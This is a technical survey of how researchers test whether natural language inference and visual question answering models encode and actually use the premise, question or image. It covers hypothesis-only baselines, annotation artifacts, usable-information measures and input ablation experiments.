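# Testing whether language-understanding models encode and use the premise, the question or the image

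## The two-input tasks, and what it means to encode or use an input

Natural language inference (NLI) and visual question answering (VQA) are standard tests of whether a machine-learning model understands language. Each task has two inputs, a pair of sentences in NLI and an image with a question in VQA. The correct answer should depend on both inputs, but models can often find it from only one. Researchers have developed several methods for finding out when this happens and what the other input contributes. These methods test different things, and a result about one is easily mistaken for a result about another.

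### Natural language inference

An NLI item is a premise followed by a hypothesis, each one sentence long. The model must label the pair "entailment" if the premise entails the hypothesis, "contradiction" if it contradicts it, and "neutral" if it does neither. For example, the premise *A dog runs through the woods near a cottage* and the hypothesis *The dog is sleeping on the ground* are labeled "contradiction".

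That label is right only if both sentences describe the same dog at the same moment. To ensure this, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) tied both sentences of every pair to one scene. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* describes the result, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which is the source of the dog item. The premises were existing photo captions. Paid online workers saw each caption without its photo and wrote three new ones: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a false example. About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs. For a tenth of these, four more people chose a label, which made five with the writer's own. At least three of the five labels agreed in 98 percent of cases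 and all five in 58 percent, with the most disagreement over neutral.

Photo captions describe concrete scenes in short sentences, so SNLI has little about time, belief or possibility. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, a corpus of 433,000 pairs collected in much the same way from ten genres of American English, including fiction, telephone calls and travel guides. Only five of the genres appear in the training data. The "matched" test set draws on those five and the "mismatched" test set on the other five. Both corpora were built for earlier models, but *Lost in Inference* (2024) uses them to evaluate large language models.

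### Visual question answering

In VQA the model receives an image and a question in ordinary language and must give a short answer. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) set out the task and presented a dataset of 204,721 photographs and 50,000 clip-art scenes, with three questions for each. The researchers asked workers to stump an imaginary smart robot with a question that any human could answer by looking at the scene, and told them to write only questions that need the image. Ten other workers then answered each question. A model's answer earns min(*n*/3, 1), where *n* is the number of workers who gave that answer, so an answer given by three or more workers counts as fully correct.

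The instruction to write questions that need the image worked only in part. For example, people can answer "What color is the banana?" with "yellow" without looking, and they will usually be right. Agrawal and colleagues had people answer questions about the photographs without seeing them. These people scored 41 percent overall and 68 percent on yes/no questions, while people who saw the images scored 83 percent overall. Seeing the image helps across the dataset as a whole, but a correct answer to the banana question is poor evidence that a person or model took account of the picture.

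### Where the two inputs meet

A neural network turns its input into an answer through a series of layers, each of which computes vectors of numbers called representations, or hidden states. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of one way to read these vectors, Belinkov (2021) writes *f* for the model and *f*ₗ(*x*) for the representation of input *x* at layer *l*. In NLI and VQA, *x* is a pair of inputs, and the layer at which the model first combines them matters a great deal.

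In one design they meet late. Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017), in *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*, built InferSent, which runs an encoder over the premise to get a vector *p* and the same encoder over the hypothesis to get a vector *h*. Their best encoder was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that passes over the words in both directions. For each dimension it keeps the largest value found at any word. A small classifier then receives

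[ *p* ; *h* ; |*p* − *h*| ; *p* ∗ *h* ]

where ∗ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, and returns one of the three labels. Nothing in the network compares the sentences before this point. The model reached 84.5 percent on SNLI. Agrawal and colleagues' best VQA model had the same shape, with an image network on one side, an LSTM for the question on the other and an entry-by-entry product to join them.

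In *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task*, Nangia, Williams and colleagues (2017) required entrants to a competition on MultiNLI to encode the two sentences separately. Each model had to turn each sentence into one fixed-length vector, with no information passing between the encoders. The organisers wanted to compare how models represent a sentence. Models without this restriction did well on NLI, but they differed mainly in how they aligned the two sentences. The restriction probably reduced accuracy somewhat. Among the baselines that Williams and colleagues trained on MultiNLI, a model that encoded the sentences separately scored 66.9 percent on the matched test, and one that let them interact scored 72.3 percent, though the two models also differ in other ways.

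In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) instead encoded both sentences together, as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) with a separator between the sentences and a special marker in front. At every layer, self-attention computes each token's vector using the vectors of all the others, so premise and hypothesis mix from the first layer on. BERT's classifier uses only the final vector *C* at the front marker. It computes softmax(*CW*ᵀ), where *W* has one row for each of the three labels and softmax turns the three scores into probabilities.

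Current vision-language models (VLMs) are also joint encoders, but in most of them information flows only from the image to the question. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors for its patches, a projection maps these into the language model's input space as image tokens, and the question follows as text. The language model lets a token draw only on tokens to its left. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) points out that because the image tokens come first in most current VLMs, their states contain nothing from the question. Similarly, any left-to-right language model that reads the premise first computes the states of the premise tokens without the hypothesis.

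A model's design determines what a test of it can establish. InferSent computes *h* from the hypothesis alone, so if a classifier can tell from *h* that the label is contradiction, it has done so without using that item's premise. It has found a shortcut, which is a regularity in the data that predicts the right answer without the reasoning the task was meant to require. Similarly, *p* can encode that the dog is running but not the conflict between running and sleeping, which arises only once the classifier has both vectors.

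Neither inference holds for BERT. The states at the premise's own tokens trivially encode the premise, so recovering "running" from the state at *runs* would be unsurprising. The state at a hypothesis token may predict the label because it already contains information from the premise. To affect the answer, information from the premise has to reach *C*, the state the classifier uses to predict the label. Similarly, in a VLM, information from the image has to get from the image tokens to the last text position, where the model starts its answer.

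### Four claims about an input

Someone who writes that a model "ignores the premise" or "understands the image" may be denying or asserting any of four claims: that the data require the input, that the representation encodes it, that the answer depends on it, or that the answer depends on it in the right way. Each claim can be true while the next is false, even for an item as simple as the dog example.

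Whether the data require the premise is a property of the corpus rather than of any particular model. Judged by the meaning of the sentences, they do, because if the premise had been *A dog naps in the woods near a cottage*, the same hypothesis would follow from it, except perhaps for the detail about the ground. But SNLI contains only what workers happened to write, and *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues, 2019) reports that 88 percent of the SNLI hypotheses containing "sleeping" are labeled contradiction. The evidence on whether the data require the premise comes from partial-input baselines, which are models trained and tested with one input withheld. A model that receives only hypotheses labels the dog item correctly and gets about 69 percent of SNLI right, compared with 34 percent for always guessing the same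 label.

A representation *encodes* the premise if a stated kind of probe can recover the relevant content from it. A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's frozen states. Probing is evidence only that the representation encodes the premise, not that the model uses it. For the dog, one could train a linear classifier on many of InferSent's premise vectors to tell moving animals from resting ones, and check whether it classifies this premise correctly. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which studies questions of cause and effect in language models, has a stricter definition. It requires the linear readout to recover the correct answer, and to recover the opposite answer when a minimal edit reverses the facts, while sham and random readouts of the same shape stay at chance. Applied to the dog, the probe would have to return "running" for the original premise and "resting" when *naps*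 replaces *runs*.

The reason is that researchers train the probe separately, after the model and on a different target, and, as Belinkov stresses, nothing in the procedure involves the model's own prediction. In BERT's last step, for example, the smaller version of the model computes the label from *C*, which has 768 dimensions. The label probabilities depend only on the differences between three scores, and three scores have two independent differences, so at most two directions in that space can affect the answer. A probe might perfectly decode whether the dog is running from the other 766, but information there cannot change the label. At earlier layers, too, a state can hold what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, describes as "leftover" information from earlier processing, which later computation never uses.

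Experiments show that probes can recover information that a model hardly uses. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines models that process nested brackets. Linear probes recovered the depth of nesting, but deleting the directions that carry depth and distance had almost no effect on performance. Blocking attention to the most recent unclosed bracket made performance collapse. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in vision transformers that count objects. Probes recovered the count from some final-layer states that no longer affected the prediction. They recovered little of the count from some middle-layer states, although copying those states into another run flipped the prediction. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model does not use the information.

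The distinction matters when a model is wrong, because failing to encode an input and failing to use it can produce the same wrong answer but need different fixes. Veikherman and colleagues give the example of a VLM that answers "green" about a red traffic light. Either the model's states never encoded the red, which calls for a better image encoder, or they encoded it but the answer didn't draw on it, which calls for changes later in the model.

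The answer *depends on* the premise, or the model *uses* it, if changing the premise with everything else held fixed would change the answer. In the dog example, the test is again to replace *runs* with *naps*, but now we check whether the model's label changes. If the model still answers "contradiction", its correct answer to the original item did not depend on what the dog was doing. A hypothesis-only model cannot settle this, because a model given both sentences may use the premise even when it could have answered without it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested a full-input RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on 600 items with edited context. The items were chosen because simpler models had got the originals right, in most cases presumably by using a shortcut. The full-input model's answers followed most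 of the edits. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and found that some full-input models do still rely on one input, depending on the task and the data.

Overall accuracy also gives a little information about whether a model uses the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger's RoBERTa scored 91 percent on SNLI with both sentences and 70 percent with the hypothesis alone. Unless a better hypothesis-only model could close that gap, the full model must use the premise on a fair number of items. We can't tell from the two figures whether the dog example is one of them. To test whether an answer depends on an input, researchers remove or edit the input at test time, or alter hidden states and check whether the answer changes.

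Suppose the label does switch to entailment when *naps* replaces *runs*. The model may have combined the words of each sentence into a description of what the dog is doing and compared the two. Or it may have matched *naps* to *sleeping* as near-synonyms, in which case it would also label *A dog runs past a man who naps near a cottage* as entailment. Both methods use the premise, but only the first uses it in the right way. Srikanth and Rudinger count use of the full input as necessary for inference and do not try to define what would be sufficient. Evidence that a model uses the premise in the right way comes from items where the intended reasoning and a named shortcut give different answers, and from interventions that trace which parts of the input the answer depends on. The example with the napping man would expose synonym matching, but a model can pass that test and still rely on another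 shortcut that no existing item tests for.

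## Models trained without one of the inputs

A partial-input baseline tests whether the data require an input. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe the procedure in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. The experimenter chooses which part of the input to keep, strips the rest from every training and test item, trains a new model from scratch on what remains, and tests it on the stripped test items. They then compare the model's accuracy with the majority baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common label.

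A model trained on premise-hypothesis pairs may do badly on a lone hypothesis simply because it was never trained on such inputs. Training a new model on hypotheses alone avoids this problem and lets the model learn whatever they reveal about the label.

### Hypothesis-only models on NLI

In the spring of 2018, three groups separately reported hypothesis-only results on SNLI, where the majority baseline is 34.3 percent. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, scored 67.0 percent with fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, scored 63.3 percent with Naive Bayes, which scores a label by multiplying the probabilities of each word given that label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues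 (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, removed the premise half of InferSent, an LSTM model, and scored 69.0 percent. Naive Bayes ignores word order but came within six points of the LSTM, so most of the signal is probably in single words.

Poliak's group ran their model on ten datasets and beat the majority baseline on six.

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Hypothesis-only (%) | Majority (%) |
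|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote one for each label | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MultiNLI, matched (development set) | Workers wrote one for each label | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SPR | Templates filled in from annotations of word roles | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| SciTail | Science questions and answers turned into statements | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| JOCI | Programs generated them | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| FN+ | Programs swapped in paraphrases | 61.1 | 57.5 |
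| ADD-1 | Premise with an adjective added or removed | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| SICK | Rules applied to existing sentences | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | Simplified captions of the same or another image | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| DPR | Premise with its pronoun replaced by a noun | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The largest relative gains are on SNLI and MultiNLI, where people wrote each hypothesis with a label in mind. Tsuchiya compared SNLI with SICK, which also draws on photo captions and has a similar vocabulary, but uses sentences made with hand-made rules. Naive Bayes did no better than the majority baseline on SICK, which suggests that the way people wrote SNLI's hypotheses caused the gains there. But SICK has only 4,500 training pairs, against SNLI's 549,367, and more than half of its items are neutral. The classifier answered "neutral" for all but eight test items, so it may have had too little training data. Saxon, Wang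 and colleagues (2021), in *PECO*, later trained RoBERTa on SICK's hypotheses and reached 60.0 percent against a majority baseline of 56.0, so SICK's hypotheses do reveal something about the labels, though far less than SNLI's.

### The give-away words and where they came from

To find the words responsible, Poliak and colleagues computed, for each word *w* and label *l*,

p(*l* | *w*) = count(*w*, *l*) / count(*w*)

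which is the share of a word's occurrences that fall under one label. "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in contradictions. "Asleep" had a score of 0.91 for contradiction and "sleeps" 0.95. For neutral, "tall" scored 0.93 and "because" 0.83, and for entailment "instrument" and "least" both scored 0.90. In MPE, where the hypothesis-only model gained nothing, the scores of the top words were mostly between 0.5 and 0.7.

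Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artifacts and trace them to the methods workers used to write quickly. Workers wrote entailed sentences by replacing a specific word in the caption with a general one (*guitar* with *instrument*) or a number with "at least". They wrote neutral sentences by adding a detail the caption left open, such as a purpose or an adjective. They wrote contradictions by using negation or by saying that someone was asleep, which conflicts with almost any activity. The word "cat" is also associated with contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

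The instructions given to workers may have caused some of these patterns. In their example about two running dogs, the true sentence was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most typical of entailment in SNLI. The neutral sentence had puppies running "to catch a stick", the kind of purpose clause that workers went on to write.

Hypothesis length also helps predict the label. The median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens, while 60 percent of entailed ones have seven or fewer. Some workers seem to have written entailed hypotheses by just deleting words from the premise. In 8.8 percent of entailed hypotheses, every word is already in the premise, compared with 0.2 percent of the others.

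A hypothesis-only model can also score well for reasons other than artifacts of this kind. On SPR, the model beat the best published full-input result of 80.6 percent, partly because the dataset includes hypotheses such as *Experts were sentient* and *The campaign was sentient*, which anyone can judge without a premise. Poliak and colleagues treat this as world knowledge. In FN+, by contrast, automatic paraphrasing left many of the non-entailed hypotheses ungrammatical. Both kinds of signal make the premise unnecessary, and accuracy alone doesn't show which one a model used.

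### Question-only models and the datasets built against them

VQA has the same problem, partly for a different reason. Workers saw the image while they wrote their questions, so they mostly asked about things in it. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) report in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that "yes" is the answer to 98 percent of questions beginning "Is there a clock", and "tennis" to 41 percent of those beginning "What sport is". A question-only LSTM scored 48.2 percent on the original dataset, and adding the image to the same basic design raised this to only 54.4 percent.

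The imbalance lies within each kind of question, so making "yes" and "no" equally common across the dataset would not have helped. Goyal and colleagues therefore built VQA v2 by balancing question by question. For each image, question and answer, a worker saw 24 similar images and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new image. A model that sees only the question must give the same answer for both images, so it gets at least one wrong.

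The balancing was incomplete. Workers could find no suitable image for 22 percent of the questions ("What color is the banana?" was a difficult case), and for about 9 percent the new majority answer matched the old one. After training on VQA v2, the question-only model still scored 43.0 percent overall and 68 percent on yes/no questions, where perfect pairing should keep it near 50. The scoring rule probably explains some of the excess, since "yes" and "no" both earn full marks when at least three of the ten workers gave each answer.

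In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) kept the imbalance but made it misleading. They pooled the labeled data and grouped questions that shared both their opening words and their answer, so "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" were grouped together if both answers were "white". They put each group entirely in training or entirely in test, while making sure that nearly all the words and answers in the test set also appeared in training. In the resulting dataset, VQA-CP ("changing priors"), the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in test. They built a version from each VQA dataset and retrained existing models on it.

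| Model, accuracy in % | VQA v1 | VQA-CP v1 | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the question type | 35.1 | 8.4 | 32.1 | 8.8 |
| Question only | 48.2 | 20.2 | 43.0 | 16.0 |
| Basic model with question and image | 54.4 | 23.5 | 51.6 | 19.7 |
| Winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge | 61.0 | 34.4 | 59.7 | 36.3 |

Accuracy fell steeply for every model, including those given the image. The drop is evidence about the models as well as the data, because the training and test images are of the same kind and only the link between question type and answer has changed. The 2016 winner still scored 14 points above the question-only model on VQA-CP v1 and 20 points above it on VQA-CP v2, so it used the image on many items.

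Low question-only scores on VQA-CP should be interpreted differently from low scores elsewhere, because the question still carries a lot of information about the answer. On yes/no questions, the question-only model got about 35 percent, well below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. Someone who knew how the split was made could score well by avoiding the answers that were common in training.

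### How much the premise adds, in bits

Accuracy is a coarse measure of what an input contributes. An accuracy of 69 percent is a large gain over a majority baseline of 34 percent but a small one over a baseline of 65 percent. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) measures, in bits, how much information a restricted set of models can extract. Shannon information instead assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, for whom an encrypted message is as informative as the plain text.

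Call that set *V*, for example all the classifiers one can get by fine-tuning BERT. Each member *f* takes an input *x*, or an empty input ∅, and returns a probability for every label. The usable information in *X* about the label *Y* is

*I*_V(*X* → *Y*) = *H*_V(*Y*) − *H*_V(*Y* | *X*)

*H*_V(*Y* | *X*) is the lowest average of −log₂ *f*[*x*](*y*) that any model in *V* can reach, where *y* is the correct label. It measures the uncertainty that remains when the best model in *V* is given the input. *H*_V(*Y*) is the same quantity with an empty input, so it measures the uncertainty that remains when the model can use only the label frequencies. *V* must also include models that ignore their input, so that an extra input never counts as negative information.

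Writing *P* for the premise and *H* for the hypothesis, what the premise adds is

*H*_V(*Y* | *H*) − *H*_V(*Y* | *P*, *H*)

The first term is the uncertainty about the label when only the hypothesis is known, estimated by the average loss of a hypothesis-only baseline on held-out data. The second is the uncertainty when both sentences are known, estimated in the same way with an ordinary NLI model.

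*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) did this for SNLI with BERT. It also defined a version for single items, which measures how much an input raises the log₂ probability of the correct label. Suppose that for the dog item the probability of "contradiction" is 0.33 with no input, 0.88 with only the hypothesis, and 0.98 with both the hypothesis and the premise. The hypothesis then contributes log₂(0.88 / 0.33), or about 1.4 bits, and the premise adds log₂(0.98 / 0.88), or about 0.16 bits.

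On the SNLI test set, the premise and hypothesis together gave BERT an average of 1.19 bits of information about the label for entailment items, 1.06 for neutral and 1.31 for contradiction. The hypothesis alone gave 0.57, 0.55 and 0.59. The three labels are almost equally common, so the overall averages are about 1.19 bits from the pair and 0.57 from the hypothesis, which means the premise adds about 0.62. The label carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, which leaves about 0.40 that BERT could not extract from the two sentences.

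So the premise contributes slightly more than the hypothesis does alone, even in a dataset notorious for its artifacts. But when Ethayarajh and colleagues shuffled the words of the input and retrained, the average fell only to 1.11 bits. A model can therefore get most of what the premise adds without knowing the word order.

### Why a failed baseline proves little

In the same experiment, the premise gave roughly zero bits alone but 0.62 bits when added to the hypothesis. An input can give no information by itself and still determine the answer when combined with another, and exclusive or (XOR) is the extreme case.

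Let the premise *P* and the hypothesis *H* be independent fair coin tosses, each 0 or 1, and let the label *Y* be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. With no input, *Y* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so *H*_V(*Y*) = 1 bit. Knowing *H* doesn't change this, because *Y* equals *P* when *H* = 0 and the opposite of *P* when *H* = 1. Therefore *H*_V(*Y* | *H*) = 1, and the hypothesis alone gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits. The premise alone also gives 0 bits. Together they determine the label, so *H*_V(*Y* | *P*, *H*) = 0 and the pair gives 1 bit. This assumes that *V* contains a model that can compute XOR. A linear classifier on the two raw bits can't, so for that family even the pair gives 0 bits.

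A good NLI dataset should resemble XOR, with labels that depend on how the two sentences relate. Feng and colleagues built two datasets to show that a worthless one can resemble XOR just as closely. For the first, they copied each SNLI item three times, gave each copy a different one of the three labels, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model can't beat chance on this dataset, while a full-input model only has to copy the label from the premise.

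A premise-only baseline would expose that trick, so the second dataset encodes the label in a pair of code words, one in each sentence.

| Code word in premise | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so a model needs both code words to determine the label, and knowing only one doesn't rule out any of the three. If the dataset consists of only these nine combinations, both partial-input baselines stay at chance, and a model with both inputs can label every example correctly without understanding any English.

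Feng and colleagues then looked for something similar in the real SNLI. Their BERT classifier scored 88.3 percent on full pairs and 70.1 percent on hypotheses alone. When they trained it on the hypothesis plus the last noun of the premise, it reached 74.6 percent, solving 15 percent of the items the hypothesis-only model had missed. In one of these, the hypothesis was *The young boy is crying* and the added noun was *camera*. The similar training items were captions of children smiling at cameras, paired with hypotheses about crying and labeled "contradiction". The word "camera" doesn't establish that this boy isn't crying, though it is arguably fair evidence of a smile. No hypothesis-only baseline could have found this pattern, because it depends on a word in the premise.

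A baseline may also fail because it was too weak, as Naive Bayes perhaps was on SICK. This problem has become common now that researchers often prompt a large language model instead of training one. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces an NLI dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two prompted 27-billion-parameter models had F1 scores of 77 to 88 percent with both sentences and 21 to 29 percent with the hypothesis alone. It concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts, but the models never trained on the dataset's hypotheses, so they had no opportunity to learn which patterns in them give away the label. Scores below the one-in-three chance level don't strengthen the conclusion, because a model that always answered "neutral" would get about 17 percent if F1 is averaged over three equally common labels.

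*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) tests multiple-choice benchmarks by giving models the answer options without the question. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the best continuation of a text, earlier work had reached up to 70 percent accuracy by prompting, while a model fine-tuned on the options alone reached 87 percent. Prompted models scored lower on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, but a fine-tuned model reached 93 percent. A low score from a prompted model is therefore weak evidence that answering a dataset's items requires the question.

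### Newer datasets

The people who built later datasets knew the 2018 baselines well, but models can still predict the labels in most of those datasets from one sentence alone. Saxon and colleagues trained single-sentence models on ten datasets, old and new. On ANLI, for which workers wrote hypotheses meant to fool a strong model, hypothesis-only accuracy is 48.2 percent, against a majority baseline of 33.5. On OCNLI, a Chinese dataset, it is 61.5 percent against 36.8. Single-sentence models gained the least over the majority baseline on a dataset in which workers had edited existing SNLI sentences to change the label. Accuracy there was 39.0 percent from the hypothesis alone and 41.9 from the premise alone, against a majority baseline of 33.9.

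Having language models write the hypotheses doesn't remove the problem. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) describes NLI datasets whose hypotheses came from three language models, including GPT-4. A hypothesis-only BERT trained on the human-written SNLI (2015) scored 72 percent on SNLI and 88 percent on the GPT-4 data, so the cues it had learned from human-written hypotheses were even more reliable in GPT-4's. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* suggests that options written by language models also make shortcuts worse in multiple-choice tests. On MMMU-Pro, a visual question-answering benchmark with ten options per question, its classifier scored 51 percent without the image or the question, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

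### What a strong baseline leaves open

A high score from a model trained without one of the inputs shows that the dataset contains a shortcut, but a model trained on both inputs may have learned that shortcut, the intended task, or some of each.

To test how far full-input models rely on the shortcut, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into "easy" items, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full-input models scored 93.4 percent on the easy items and 72.7 percent on the hard ones. They concluded that the models rely heavily on artifacts. That is plausible, but the score may also have dropped because items without an obvious cue are harder for any reader. And 72.7 percent on items where the hypothesis alone misled a classifier suggests that the model was often using the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger provide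 more direct evidence. They edited the premises, and a full-input model's answers mostly followed the edits.

The evidence for current language models is also mixed. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) tested models that write out their reasoning on two question sets, ARC and MMLU, giving them the answer options without the question. Longer reasoning did not significantly raise their accuracy, so they were not using the extra steps to find more shortcuts. But their written reasoning often followed the same strategies with the question as without it.

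Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, varied when models saw the answer options, across 27 language models and 15 benchmarks. Large models that reasoned after seeing the options tended to do significantly better than when they answered without options, because they exploited information in the options. When the models had to finish reasoning before the options appeared, their multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to how well they answered without options. The models in this comparison had the full input, and they used the options for more than choosing a final letter. This doesn't show that they ignored the question, since checking each option against it would also raise their scores.

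## Removing or changing an input at test time

In input ablation, researchers remove, replace or degrade one input of a trained model and check whether its answers change. This tests the model itself, whereas a partial-input baseline is a separate model whose accuracy mainly reflects the data. Ablation requires neither new training nor access to hidden states, so researchers can also use it to test commercial models.

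### Four ways to change an input

The table shows the four kinds of change applied to the dog item and to a photo of a red traffic light with the question "What color is the light?"

| Change | Premise: *A dog runs through the woods near a cottage* | Photo of a red traffic light |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting | No premise, or a filler such as *Something is happening* | No image, or a black one |
| Swapping | The premise of some other item | A photo of something else |
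| Editing | *A dog naps in the woods near a cottage* | The same light showing green |
| Degrading | The premise without its nouns | A blurred copy |

Editing the input is the most direct test because the edited item has a new correct answer. The other three changes usually leave too little information to answer, so the right response becomes "neutral" in NLI and a refusal in VQA. Researchers often still score the model against the original answer and use the drop in accuracy to measure how much it relied on the input.

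With this measure, a model's answer may change because the altered input is unlike anything it met in training, and not because information is missing. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) discusses the deletion of every noun from MultiNLI items. Encoders such as RoBERTa lose accuracy on these items, but training on noun-free sentences recovers most of the loss, and RoBERTa then reaches 77.7 percent. So the noun-free sentences still contain most of what a model needs to predict the labels. Much of the original drop probably came from the unfamiliar input, unless the retrained model learned shortcuts that the original one hadn't used.

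For large language models, putting examples in the prompt doesn't work as well as retraining. OLMo 3 32B, an open language model, kept 23 percent of its above-chance performance on the first round of ANLI when the nouns were removed. Five ordinary examples in the prompt raised this to 31 percent, and so did five examples without nouns, so the examples helped in general but the model didn't adapt to the missing nouns.

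### Early tests on images and questions

In *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016) gave three trained models the image and only the first part of each question. For 40 percent of questions, the simplest model, an image network joined to an LSTM, gave the same answer with half the question as with all of it. The figures were 49 and 45 percent for the other two models, which used attention to weight some regions of the image more than others. The simplest model's accuracy fell from 54 percent with the full question to about 37 percent with half of it and 24 percent with the image alone.

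In this dataset, the opening words of a question, such as "Is there a clock", often predict the answer well. On yes/no questions, one of the attention models was about as accurate after the first few words as after the whole question. Agrawal and colleagues describe the models as jumping to conclusions, but they also point out that a model that has learned the statistics of the data will behave like this.

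They also checked how answers varied between images, using 263 questions that each occurred with at least 25 images. The simplest model gave the same answer for at least half of the images on 56 percent of these questions, and the attention models did so on 42 and 40 percent. An unchanging answer can be correct, so these figures alone don't show that the models ignored the image. For example, workers wrote "What covers the ground?" when they saw snow, so "snow" is right nearly every time. When a model gave the same answer for just over half of a question's images, its accuracy on that question was on average higher than on the whole dataset. Swapping images is therefore informative only if the correct answer also changes, as it does in most of the image pairs that Goyal and colleagues built for VQA v2.

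Agrawal and colleagues compared the question and the image by replacing the vector for one of them with its average. Restoring the question changed about 40 percent more answers than restoring the image, so the question had more influence on these models.

Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021), in *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, used averages in a similar way on five BERT-style models that take an image and its caption and had learned to fill in hidden words and name the object in a hidden part of the image. They tested each skill with the other input intact, with only the matching part removed, and with all of it removed. For example, a model might have to predict the hidden word "girl" without the part of the photo that shows the girl. They replaced the removed image regions with the average region vector to keep the input within the range the models were trained on.

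The models relied on the image to predict words much more than they relied on the caption to name objects. Removing the image made word prediction up to 25 percent worse, while removing the caption made object prediction only 1 to 10 percent worse. Changing the training loss, the starting weights and the pretraining procedure had little effect on this gap. The more likely cause is that the object labels came from an automatic detector and were often wrong, and a caption is little help in predicting a wrong label.

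The average vectors did not entirely solve the problem of strange inputs. Frank and colleagues also trained a text-only BERT on the same captions. The image-and-text models predicted words better than this BERT when they had the image, and worse when they didn't. Removing the image therefore hurt their predictions by more than the margin by which they had beaten BERT. Part of this drop may come from receiving a row of identical average vectors in place of a picture. Or, because the models always had an image in training, they may never have learned to predict words from text alone as well as BERT did.

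### Edited premises

In NLI, one can remove the premise by replacing it with a sentence that carries almost no information. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) replaced every SNLI premise with "Something is happening." and tested RoBERTa on easy items, which a hypothesis-only classifier gets right, and hard items, which it gets wrong. RoBERTa scored 51.4 percent on the easy items and 28.1 percent on the hard ones. After the replacement, the correct label for nearly every pair is "neutral", and a model that always gave that answer would score about a third against the original labels if the three were equally common. RoBERTa was evidently still using cues in the hypothesis. But the new premise gave it little else to use, so the test doesn't establish how much it relies on those cues when the premise is informative.

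Srikanth and Rudinger addressed this by editing premises so that the correct label changed. Half of their 600 items came from SNLI, with 50 for each of the six possible changes of label. In one, they kept the hypothesis *A little girl is riding her ox in a desert* but replaced a premise that contradicts it, in which the girl is walking an ox in a green field, with one that entails it, in which the ox carries her through the Sahara. One researcher wrote the edits by hand, and the other labeled them without seeing the old or new label. Their agreement was substantial (a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

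The other 300 items test defeasible inference, in which a third sentence, the update, makes a neutral hypothesis more or less likely. For instance, the premise is that a man is sitting in a dim restaurant, and the hypothesis is that he is eating. The update that he is browsing a menu weakens the hypothesis. A model can often guess from the update alone whether the label is "strengthens" or "weakens". A RoBERTa given only the update scored 65 percent, compared with 82 percent for one given all three sentences. For these items, the researchers kept the premise and the update fixed and edited the hypothesis so that the label flipped.

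For every original item, either a RoBERTa model without the context or a simple word-counting model with the full input had predicted the correct label. The word-counting model got only 16 percent of the edited SNLI items and 24 percent of the edited defeasible items right. RoBERTa with the full input did far better. The table gives its accuracy on the edited SNLI items, in percent.

| Original label | Edited to entailment | Edited to neutral | Edited to contradiction |
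|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76 | 76 |
| Neutral | 42 | – | 78 |
| Contradiction | 90 | 78 | – |

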